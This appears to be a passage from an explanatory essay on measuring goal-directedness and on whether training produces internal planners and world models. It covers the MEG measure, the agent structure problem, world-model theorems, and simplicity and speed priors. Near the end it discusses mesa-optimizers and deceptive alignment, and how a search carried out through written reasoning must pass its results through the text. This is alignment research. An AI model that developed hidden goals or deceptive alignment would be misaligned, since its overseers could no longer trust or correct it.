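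We often don't know what a system might be pursuing. In that case, MEG is the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class. A second algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts the network and β together. This search can get stuck below the highest score, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

**Proved properties.** Multiplying a utility function by a non-zero constant or adding a constant to it leaves MEG unchanged. Doubling every utility, for example, halves the best β. The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would give this mouse a negative score. MEG is zero for a policy that acts uniformly at random and for any goal that the system's decisions can't influence. It is highest for a policy that is uniquely the best or worst at its goal.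 This maximum is the sum of ln n over the decisions, so larger problems allow higher scores.

Another theorem is that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. For example, a system that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week is also goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, so we don't have to look far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness.

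MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The policy starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the top-right one without entering the cliff squares along the top row. Wind blows it an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 for every other square.

In the first experiment, the policies took an increasing share of their actions at random. MEG for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 with 10% random actions to almost zero with 80%. For a learned utility function, it fell from 26.1 to about 0.1 over the same range. The two values differ so much at 10% probably because the model policies rarely make costly mistakes, while the real policies moved at random as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

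The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to four. As the region grew, the optimal policies' scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues say the scores fell overall because many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. Scores for the learned utility function stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this well.

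If the thermostat's rule is the single best way to keep the room near the setting, it scores the full 0.69 nats per decision. The lookup table again gets the same score as the planner. MEG depends heavily on which variables the utility function can refer to. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would mean little. If we leave out the variable that a system pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. And because MEG averages over the situations a policy visits, two nearly identical policies can score very differently if their first moves lead to different situations.

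### Classifiers

Xu and Rivera wanted a measure that is easier to compute, and trained classifiers to estimate one. They compare several ways to generate a policy. One is to pick a policy uniformly at random. Another is to pick a random reward function and then find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. In a third, the reward function is sparse, so only a few states or transitions carry any reward. Goal-directedness is the ratio

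G(π) = P(π | generated from a random reward function) / P(π | picked at random)

or a similar ratio for another pair of methods. A policy that is optimal for many reward functions therefore scores highly. If a classifier sees equal numbers of both kinds and gives probability p that π came from a reward function, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p), so p = 0.9 means G = 9. The ratio can't exceed the number of possible policies. A thermostat with two readings and two actions has only four, so it scores at most 4.

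Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them for an optimal policy and paired the rest with random policies, then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less. The next most useful was how many other states it could reach directly from the states it visited. A neural network did no better than logistic regression. The classifiers could not separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, and in environments with less structure they struggled to tell even optimal policies from random ones.

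In Taxi, a simulation of a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger, Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and the classifiers did separate the two groups. They call the tests on other policies inconclusive. For one test, they altered trained policies to move in about half the states where they would have stayed put. The classifiers rated the original policies as products of a random reward function, and rated the altered ones the same way with even more confidence.

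They also fine-tuned two versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. The dense version learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each solution, and the sparse version learned from one random token. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally. On a second maths dataset, the classifier correctly rated models trained on one token as sparsest, followed by models trained on ten tokens and then models trained on all of them.

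I don't think this shows that the classifier detects goal-directedness. It learned which loss had trained each model, and the experiment doesn't establish that a model trained on one token per solution pursues goals more than the other. Still, a reliable test on activations could in principle tell the planner from the lookup table, which no behavioural measure can do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural measures with tests on activations.

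### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On Dennett's account, several interpretations of a system can be equally good, as long as each predicts well in its own context. A researcher who bases a measure on that account therefore can't also claim that it reveals a property the system has independently of the interpretation. They say such a measure shows how well a formal model fits the system.

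They also identify more specific problems. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and we can't tell which from its behaviour without endless further tests. If two mice each respond to what the other might do, a causal model with a single agent no longer applies, and the game-theoretic methods that could replace it quickly require too much computation.

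Rajcic and Søgaard also do not expect that looking inside a system will reveal its goals. Different internal mechanisms can implement the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse is after cheese but knows only that it is looking for something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only classified points and never acted on anything. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might be due to the classifiers they used, though linear and non-linear ones both failed.

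*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a stated set of candidate goals. I think this is right. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but everyone who measures it correctly in the same frame gets the same number. Similarly, two people who agree on the utility functions, the variables and the environment will compute the same MEG for a given policy. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them, but they reject the claim that a system is goal-directed independently of any such assumptions.

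### A bias relative to a measure

We can therefore state a bias towards agents, but only relative to a measure. In the formula from the previous section, we can replace "agent" with "policy that scores at least t on the measure". We need a baseline to call the resulting probability high or low. Giving equal weight to every policy that fits the data is a poor baseline, because the result depends on how we count policies. Comparing two learning algorithms is easier. If we train many networks with each algorithm on the same data, and all of them fit it equally well, a consistent difference in average scores shows that the algorithm with the higher average is more biased towards goal-directed policies by that measure.

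We also have to choose which environments to score the policies in. In the fixed training maze, the stored list and the planner get the same MEG. In mazes with new walls and cheese positions, the planner scores far higher for the goal of reaching the cheese. A policy that always goes to the top-right corner would score poorly for that goal, but it would score highly if the utility function could refer to the character's position.

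Different measures can give opposite results. If an algorithm mostly produced thermostat-like rules, MEG per decision would indicate a strong bias towards agents, while Kosoy's measure or the causal test would indicate a bias against them. A claim about bias is more convincing if it holds under several measures. Even then, inferring agent-like structure from a behavioural score requires a theorem that links the two.

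When a measure is based on description length, part of the result can also follow from the definition. Any policy does at least as well as itself, so its score on Kosoy's measure can't exceed the length of its own shortest program. A strong enough bias towards short programs would therefore keep scores low even if training produced only planners.

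## When agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure

Some researchers hope to prove that any system that performs well enough in enough different situations must have agent-like structure. If this were true, inductive bias would not affect whether training produces an agent. Nobody has proved it, and the closest results show only that sufficiently general policies carry information about how their environment works. This is a weaker conclusion, because a policy can carry this information without planning.

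### The agent structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He said the question was not well specified, and he mostly doubted that anyone could define the two terms so that the claim was both true and useful. He suggested that one possible definition of agent-like architecture was a system that has a world model and a goal, and searches for an output that leads to the goal according to the model.

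A lookup table that copies an agent's behaviour seems to be a counterexample, since the table itself has no agent-like structure. Garrabrant answered that almost every table of that size produces useless behaviour, and perhaps the only way to find a good one is to use an agent to search for it. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. The last option covers a program that prints every possible table, because someone would still have to pick out the good one.

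This allowance protects the conjecture but makes it much less informative about training. Every trained network has gradient descent and a team of engineers in its causal history. If either counts as agent-like structure, the conjecture is true of every trained network, even one that only plays back six stored moves. It then can't help us find out whether the network itself is an agent.

In 2022, John Wentworth restated the problem as a claim about a system's internal structure. He conjectured that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states, then it very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Proving that the system behaves as if it had these parts would not be enough. By "search" he means a component that receives a problem or goal, returns a plan, and exchanges almost no other information with the rest of the system, whether or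 not it checks every possible action. The world model must be a separate component in the same sense.

Agent-like behaviour may not require separate components for modelling the world and planning. One commenter described a program that starts with some plan, samples a few world models that fit its observations, adjusts the plan to do slightly better under them, and repeats. In the long run it arrives at the same plan as a program that first models the world and then plans. But it never stores its overall beliefs about the world, and someone reading its code would struggle to say which part was modelling and which was planning. The first program generally needs more computation than the second, so a theorem showing that the components must be separate may need a condition on efficiency as well as on performance.

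### The 2024 formalization

Alex Altair and a team of six tried to make the problem mathematical during AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* lists the objects that a theorem would need:

- A class of environments. Each environment receives an action, updates its state and returns an observation. The class has to be varied, or a simple rule, such as following the wall in a maze, may do well.
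- A class of policies. Each policy receives an observation, updates its memory and returns an action. The definition has to capture how a policy works inside, and the class has to include tables, planners and anything that a real network might compute.
- A performance measure, which is one number for how well a policy has done across all the environments by time T. The natural choice is expected utility, which requires a probability for each environment.
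- A degree of agent structure, which might be 0 for a table and 1 for an ideal agent. The ideal agent has a world model that it updates on observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values that selects the preferred outcome.

We then discard every policy whose performance at time T falls more than ε short of the ideal, and every policy whose description is longer than L bits. The hoped-for theorem would supply a function f such that, for every policy π that remains,

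agent structure of π ≥ f(T, ε, L)

A function that is always zero satisfies this trivially. Ideally f would approach 1 as T grows, ε shrinks and L falls. (L must stay long enough for an actual agent to fit, because otherwise no policy that performs well may be left.)

The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables, which can match any policy's performance exactly but take far longer to describe. Altair also suggests a robustness condition. For any finite table, a larger class of environments may produce histories that the table has no row for, whereas a policy with agent structure might still work.

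A limit on description length, however, restricts which policies the learner can return, so it is an inductive bias rather than a fact about the task. If somebody proved this version of the theorem, it would show that good performance together with a bias towards short programs produces agents, not that good performance alone is enough. The robustness condition avoids this problem, but it helps only if the system also has to perform well in the larger class of environments.

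The team did not prove a theorem, and Altair writes that they don't even have a conjecture, because a conjecture must be precise and most of these objects still lack definitions. He thinks some version of the idea is probably true, but allows that a family of policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure. He says a disproof would be equally exciting.

### What coherence theorems assume and derive

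The agent structure problem is part of a wider research programme that Wentworth proposed in *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), a year before his restatement. A selection theorem describes what kind of agent a selection process, such as evolution, a market or machine learning, will favour in a broad class of environments. Here "kind" covers the agent's components, how they exchange information, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. Existing theorems typically assume some of these things and derive others.

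Coherence theorems are the standard example. *Understanding Selection Theorems* describes a simplified version, which assumes that selection favours agents that gain the most of some measurable, exchangeable resource, such as money. It also assumes that every agent distinguishes between possible states of the world, and that its actions are bets, which may use up some of the resource now and return some later depending on the state. These assumptions imply that the best way to decide is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, and that any agent that decides differently loses to one that doesn't.

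The same essay gives an example of how an agent can lose. A cleaning robot prefers a polished floor when the floor is bare and a bare floor when it is polished. It applies the polish, strips it off and applies it again, using up supplies and never reaching the next room. A robot with one fixed ranking of floors polishes once and moves on. If we repeatedly select the better prototype, we end up with robots that behave as though they had consistent preferences.

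The robot can behave this way without storing or consulting a utility function. For this reason, Wentworth ruled out coherence theorems as solutions to his 2022 problem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that theorems of this type let us assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random, which need not have learned anything about its environment.

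The assumptions are also hard to satisfy. In a comment on *Selection Theorems*, Rohin Shah says that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour on their own. They need a further assumption, for example that there is a resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Without that assumption, we could say that the cleaning robot likes polishing and stripping floors, and that it spends its supplies on exactly what it wants. Shah still considers the programme worthwhile, although he would rather study particular ways developers might build advanced AI.

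Another commenter, DragonGod, objects that the theorems assume preferences that never change, don't depend on how the agent reached its present state, and rank every pair of options. For example, a firm whose two owners must both approve any change never makes a trade that leaves both of them worse off, so nobody can drain its money through a series of bad deals. But when the owners disagree about two options, the firm keeps whichever one it already has, and no single utility function describes that. Wentworth accepts this sort of criticism. He argues that agents with internal state can behave like a committee whose members have different utility functions, and notes that networks trained by reinforcement learning often have such state.

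DragonGod also doubts that "agent" is the right category. Language models that have only learned to predict text are powerful but don't fit the usual picture of an agent. A theorem that assumes an agent can't be used to work out whether training will produce one.

### The Gooder Regulator Theorem

Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem comes closer to a result about internal structure. It repairs a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. Such a policy need not be a model of anything, since a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic.

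In Wentworth's version, the system receives data X about a hidden state S and keeps only a summary M. It then receives further information Y, which affects how its actions will score, and uses M and Y to choose an action. Selection favours systems that score highly and whose summaries contain little information. If Y can vary the task enough, the best summary is equivalent to P(S | X), the probability of each hidden state given the data.

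Suppose someone looks at the morning sky, can keep only one short note, and will later be offered a bet on rain at odds they don't yet know. If they write down the exact probability of rain, they can decide whether to accept the bet at any odds, whereas "probably rain" wouldn't always be enough. Recording anything else, such as the shape of the clouds, would waste space.

So the theorem shows that the system contains a world model, but not that it has a planner or a goal. Coherence theorems establish only how a system behaves. The theorem assumes, however, that the system has a separate component in the position of M, which an ordinary neural network may not have. It also favours small summaries, which is again a form of simplicity bias.

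### Causal world models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether an agent has to learn a causal model to cope with new conditions or whether other inductive biases would be sufficient. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, so it predicts what happens when somebody changes one of them. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that affects its score but not the environment. This covers prediction and classification but not moving through a maze.
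- No single policy is best for every possible state of affairs in the environment.
- The agent knows what change has occurred and responds optimally. This has to hold for every local intervention, which sets or shifts a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and for every random mixture of such interventions.

For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, the agent's policies are enough to recover the complete causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence the score. The exceptions are finely tuned cases that have probability zero if we draw the task from any smooth distribution. If the agent falls short of the best possible score by up to δ, we can recover an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for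 all these changes.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent scores 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. When someone makes the sky cloudy, it rains with probability 0.8. An experimenter who doesn't know this number can recover it as follows:

1. Tell the agent that the sky will be cloudy and that, with probability 1 − q, somebody will also prevent any rain.
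2. The chance of rain is now 0.8q, so an optimal agent takes the umbrella when 0.8q is more than 0.5, which means when q is more than 0.625.
3. Vary q and observe that the agent switches at 0.625.
4. Divide 0.5 by 0.625 to get 0.8.

The experimenter can repeat this with a clear sky. If the two probabilities differ, cloud cover influences rain. The agent could not pass such tests using correlations alone. Rain often follows a low barometer reading, but an agent that relied only on the reading would take its umbrella even if somebody had set the needle to low by hand.

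The agent has to handle every local intervention on every relevant variable, which is far more than we can expect of a real system. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to reveal less complete models. They also expect the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but they did not prove this.

### General agents and world models

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that do affect their environment. It concerns pursuing many goals in one environment rather than coping with changes to it. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe, and every state can be reached from every other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the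 dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Then we can calculate an estimate of P from the policy alone, with

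|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201. Even an agent that fails most of the time must encode an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals. For rare transitions, though, the error can be large compared with P.

The proof again finds the point where the agent switches. Take the mouse on the ice, whose steps to the right succeed with probability 0.75. We give it a goal that requires it to return to the middle square and step right 100 times, and that it can achieve in either of two ways. One way succeeds if at most r of the steps take it to the right, and the other if more than r do. The mouse can't control how often it slips, so it can only pursue the more likely alternative, and we can tell from its actions which one that is. An optimal mouse bets on "more than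 r" when r is 74 and on "at most r" when r is 75, which puts P close to 0.75. A less reliable mouse may switch too early or too late, so its behaviour gives a range instead. Doing this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The researchers still recovered models of the environment from the agents' policies, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle.

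The result provably fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can be optimal without encoding any information about the transition probabilities. Whether a task requires an agent to have a world model therefore depends on how many steps ahead the agent has to consider.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe and to policies with some randomness. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to compute a model. Partial observability matters for the agent structure problem because Wentworth had said that a solution that assumes no hidden state would not be good enough. His other requirement, a result about the policy's internal parts, is still unmet, because these theorems are about what we can compute from its behaviour.

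### Whether a world model implies a planner or a goal

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many different things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video. In the theorems, an agent has a world model if someone who knows its policy could calculate how the environment behaves, which is quite a weak requirement.

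A lookup table can meet that standard. We could write the umbrella agent's decisions in a table with a row for every value of q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The entries change from "leave it" to "take it" at about 0.625, so the table encodes the 0.8 chance of rain, although that number appears nowhere in it and looking up a row involves no prediction. The 2025 theorem also applies to any table that lists the right action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

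One objection is that no such table would fit in a real network. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* develops this into an informal argument. A system with limited memory stores good responses to situations spread as widely as possible, and each response also works in situations that are similar enough. Suppose situations lie along a line 1,000 units long and each response works up to 5 units away. Covering the whole line takes 100 responses, so a system with room for only 50 can cover at most half of it. If the environment is too varied for the available memory, the system will often face situations that none of its stored responses fit. Training then favours a system that works out what state the world is in and calculates a response.

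The essay does not claim that the system must search over possible actions, because the system might calculate the right action directly from the state of the world, as a pocket calculator works out a sum. The essay presents the need for a world model as a strong result of the argument and leaves the conditions that would require search for further work.

A system can have a world model without having a goal. In the 2025 theorem somebody else supplies the goal, so an agent that meets the theorem's conditions can pursue any of a huge range of goals and need not have one of its own. A weather simulation has a detailed model of the world and no goal. Richens and colleagues note that some safety proposals rely on this difference and aim to build systems that only predict. If a system does have a goal, a world model makes it more capable of pursuing that goal, but we can't infer from the model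 what the goal is.

### Tables, ant colonies and frozen policies

Whether a lookup table refutes Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture depends on how the table was made. If somebody ran a planner and wrote down its actions, the conjecture holds, because the planner is in the table's causal history. But a mindless process could also fill in the table by changing one row at random, keeping the change if the score improves, and repeating. We would then have to decide whether trial and error is agent-like.

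An ant colony finds food and brings it back to the nest under many conditions, yet no ant has a map of the area or a plan for the colony. Evolution, which produced the colony, doesn't represent the future or compare plans either. If agent-like architecture means separate components for modelling and planning, then the colony is a counterexample even to the weaker claim that agent-like behaviour requires such an architecture somewhere in the system or its causal history.

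We can avoid this by loosening the definitions. Ants' scent trails carry information about where food is, so we could call them a world model. Evolution tries out variants and keeps the successful ones, so we could call it a search, and Garrabrant was inclined to define search broadly enough to include it. But if any information about the world is a model and any process that improves outcomes is a search, the conjecture is true almost by definition. A useful version needs definitions strict enough to exclude some successful systems, and a proof that those systems can't succeed beyond some point. Garrabrant suggested that there may be such a point, with evolution alone producing little more than fixed routines, like those of some wasps, which always respond to the same stimulus in the same way.

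Q-learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning, is a more relevant case for AI. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action. After each step it updates the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets the size of the update and γ discounts later rewards. When training ends, the numbers stop changing and the policy takes the action with the highest number in its current state.

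Suppose we train such a policy in the small maze with the cheese in the top-right corner, and it learns accurate values for every square. If we push it off its route, it finds its way back to the corner from wherever it lands, which the stored list of six moves can't do. By the behavioural definition, it is slightly agent-like. But if the state includes only its position, it still walks to the old corner after we move the cheese. The trained policy looks up a few numbers and picks the largest, without comparing routes. During training, the learning algorithm used experience to get more reward, so one can argue that the policy's causal history contained something agent-like but the policy itself does not.

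Freezing a policy's weights stops it from learning by changing them, but the policy need not be a lookup table inside. We could in principle write out any fixed, deterministic policy as a table from histories to actions, even the grid planner, which computes a new route whenever the walls change although its program stays the same. Similarly, a deep network that learns Q-values could compute them in many ways, some of which might involve planning.

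### What is left for inductive bias to decide

These theorems don't establish whether agent-like behaviour on narrow tasks requires agent-like structure. A single fixed maze, or a set of goals that are all one step away, doesn't satisfy their assumptions.

For broad tasks, the theorems rule out any policy that encodes nothing about how its environment works, because such a policy can't handle long and varied goals there, whatever algorithm produced it. These policies don't fit, so they drop out of the total in the formula for the probability of an agent. Removing them probably makes an agent more likely, because an agent needs a world model anyway. But the remaining policies still include planners, direct calculations and, if the network is large enough, tables.

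The theorems also assume an agent that does well at every goal up to some depth, or after every local intervention, but training covers only a small sample of these goals or interventions. A network can do well on the sample and fail on the rest, as the CoinRun networks did when the coin moved. So whether training produces a policy general enough for the theorems to apply also depends partly on inductive bias.

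When training returns such a policy, the bias of training still affects whether the policy stores its knowledge of the world in a separate model or spreads it across many rules, whether it searches over actions, and which goal it pursues when nobody supplies one. The attempts to derive more than this, including Altair's limit on description length and the argument from limited memory, all add a constraint on the size of the policy. How far they succeed depends on how strongly real training favours small policies and whether a planner is the smallest policy that can do the task.

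## Whether simplicity and speed favour internal search

A planner is usually a much shorter program than a table of all its decisions, but it takes longer to run. A bias towards short programs therefore tends to favour internal search, and a bias towards fast programs tends to work against it. The balance depends on how the learning algorithm trades length against time, and on whether a short program is still small when built out of network weights.

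### Three ways to score a program

Let ℓ be the length of a program in bits and t the number of operations it performs.

A prior based only on length gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves the weight. It goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and ignores running time. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objects that Solomonoff's measure assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Under his alternative, the total probability of all data that need more than about n units of computation is about 1/n.

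Leonid Levin's measure adds a program's length in bits, ℓ, to the logarithm of its running time, t. The total is ℓ + log₂ t, which corresponds to a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t. Doubling the running time raises the measure as much as adding one bit of length. A program that is 100 bits shorter than another can run 2¹⁰⁰ times as long before it loses its advantage, so in practice length matters far more than time.

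A linear time penalty can be added to length, giving a score of ℓ + λt, where ℓ is the length, t is the number of operations, and λ is the penalty per operation in bits. The time penalty for a trillion operations is then a trillion times the penalty for one.

All three scores depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but Carlsmith points out that it is often unclear whether that constant is small enough to ignore.

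### A lookup table against a planner

Suppose a task lasts 10 steps. At each step, the policy receives one of 4 observations and chooses one of 4 actions. There are 4 possible histories at the first step, 16 at the second and so on, so a complete lookup table needs

4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 entries

Each entry stores one of four actions in 2 bits, so the table takes 2,796,200 bits. A lookup takes so few operations that we can ignore them here.

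Suppose a planner for the same task takes 10,000 bits and 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) operations. That is enough for one operation on each of the 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰ possible sequences of actions and observations.

| Measure | Cost of the table (bits) | Cost of the planner (bits) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | 2,796,200 | 10,000 | Planner |
| ℓ + log₂ t | about 2,796,200 | 10,040 | Planner |
| ℓ + λt, at 1 bit per million operations | about 2,796,200 | about 1,109,500 | Planner |
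| ℓ + λt, at 1 bit per 100,000 operations | about 2,796,200 | about 11,005,000 | Table |

Levin's measure adds only 40 bits to the planner's total for its trillion operations. If the penalty is instead linear in the number of operations, the table has the lower total when one bit is equivalent to fewer than about 395,000 operations.

Longer tasks widen the difference between the measures. An eleventh step makes the table four times as large but gives the planner sixteen times as many sequences to check. At one bit per million operations, the planner's total is then about 17.6 million bits and the table's about 11.2 million, so the table now has the lower total. Under Levin's measure, the extra step adds only 4 bits to the planner's total. A planner that skipped unpromising sequences could have a much lower total. If it needed only 2²⁰ operations for the ten-step task, its total would be lower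 than the table's even at one bit per operation.

These results also depend on comparing the planner only with the table. If the observations never vary, a policy can store a list of ten moves in 20 bits, which beats the planner under every measure. At 2 bits per move, the list takes more bits than the planner only if the route exceeds 5,000 moves. In a varied environment, a set of rules might take 200,000 bits and 1,000 operations. It would lose to the planner under the first two measures but beat both the planner and the table at one bit per million operations.

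*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 essay, describes search as a way to make a program shorter but slower. A game-playing program that uses plain tree search has to examine many moves. Adding a network that suggests promising moves makes the program longer but reduces the number it has to examine. A stronger speed bias may therefore lead to more stored knowledge and less search, rather than a sudden switch from planners to lookup tables.

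Levin's rate of one bit per doubling of running time is also roughly the rate at which blind search loses its advantage over writing the policy out directly. Suppose a good policy is 1,000 bits long and a very short program can find it by trying all programs of up to that length. The search program is about 1,000 bits shorter, but it takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as running the policy, which adds 1,000 bits and cancels the saving. If each doubling added only half a bit, the search's total would be about 500 bits lower than the policy's. A better search that needed only 2⁵⁰⁰ tries would have the same advantage under Levin's measure.

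### The 2019 conditions for mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues that defined mesa-optimizers, also discusses what makes training likely to produce them. Its arguments are theoretical because Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems than existed then.

**Task diversity.** They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training can do P bits of this work, and the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. If training spends everything on tuning responses, each situation gets P/N bits. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a search process that supplies x bits of its own in every situation. Each situation then gets

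(P − f(x))/N + x

so building the search pays when N is greater than f(x)/x. For example, let P be 10,000 and suppose that a search process worth 20 bits costs 2,000 to build. With ten situations, tuning alone gives each one 1,000 bits, while tuning plus search gives 820. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 10 and 28. The two are equal at 100 situations.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which gave plants fairly simple fixed responses and gave some animals brains that can work out what to do in a new situation. They call the model a toy with many questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is probably that nothing learned for one situation helps in another. But avoiding walls is useful in every maze, so a few tuned rules can cover many mazes, and the effective N may be much smaller than the number of mazes.

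A mesa-optimizer compresses the policy it carries out, because training has to encode only a way to search for good actions, not the actions themselves. Hubinger and colleagues expect the most compression in tasks such as chess, where positions vary enormously but one general method works for all of them. A classifier trained on random noise could not be compressed this way. Training can favour compression because of a penalty on weights, an architecture that tends to fit simple functions, or the network's limited size.

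Developers typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured doing most of the optimization during training, which would produce a network of well-tuned heuristics with no search of its own. They saw chess and go as exceptions because the best programs used a hand-written procedure to search through moves while playing. They thought a network without such a procedure would plausibly have to learn something like it to play chess well. AlphaGo's policy network plays go well without any search, which suggests that heuristics can achieve more than they expected.

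The paper also discusses factors other than the amount of computation. A network that predicts people may need to represent how they plan, and it might reuse that representation for its own planning. But gradient descent can only reach a search algorithm if the steps towards it improve performance, and a partly formed search algorithm may be useless.

### Why a loop can be expensive in a network

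The main objection to the argument from compression is that a feedforward network cannot loop as an ordinary program can. In Python, code that improves a plan a thousand times is about as long as code that improves it twice, because a loop runs the same lines again. A feedforward network passes numbers through its layers once, from first to last, so it needs a thousand copies of the improving step to improve a plan a thousand times in a row. If one copy takes 10,000 weights, a thousand copies take 10 million.

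Gradient descent also has to build each copy separately. It calculates the change to each weight as if the others were fixed, and it has no way to copy a step it has built in one layer into the next. A search algorithm that is short in Python may therefore need many weights and be hard for gradient descent to find.

If each of the 2⁴⁰ operations of the planner in the earlier example needed a separate weight, a feedforward version would have about 1.1 trillion weights. The table would need only 2.8 million, even if each weight stored just one bit. The planner is therefore about 280 times shorter than the table as a program, but would be about 390,000 times larger as a network. This is an extreme case, since a better planner would need fewer operations and some architectures use the same weights at many positions.

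Carlsmith distinguishes the two kinds of simplicity in this example. "Re-writing simplicity" is how short the network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python, and "parameter simplicity" is how few weights the network uses to implement it. He mostly uses parameter simplicity because it is closer to a resource that training has to allocate. The compactness of search in Python is evidence that it needs few weights only if the two kinds of simplicity go together, and they may not for long loops.

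The objection is much weaker for small searches. A network that compares four routes side by side and picks the best doesn't need a loop.

### Recurrence and written reasoning

A recurrent network passes its internal state through the same weights at every time step. If 10,000 weights can improve a plan once, they can improve it a thousand times over a thousand time steps. Hubinger and colleagues thought such networks were more likely to become mesa-optimizers, because they can store intermediate results and continue the calculation later. Bush and colleagues found planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban.

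Most language models are transformers, which apply the same weights to every token of their input. They process these tokens in parallel, without a loop that sends a result back through the layer that produced it. Writing out a chain of reasoning creates a loop, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next and all the layers run again. A model with 100 layers can take 100 layer steps in sequence in one pass, but up to 100,000 over a chain of 1,000 tokens, using the same weights. The written tokens are the only route from the last layer back to the first, so a search that depends on this loop has to pass its intermediate results through the text.

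Written reasoning also allows a different kind of speed bias. A fixed number of layers limits a network's serial computation equally on every input, but a chain of reasoning can be short for an easy question and long for a hard one. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* suggests that training could penalise average running time if it favours the shortest chain that reaches the answer. This penalty might remove planning on easy inputs but leave it on hard ones.

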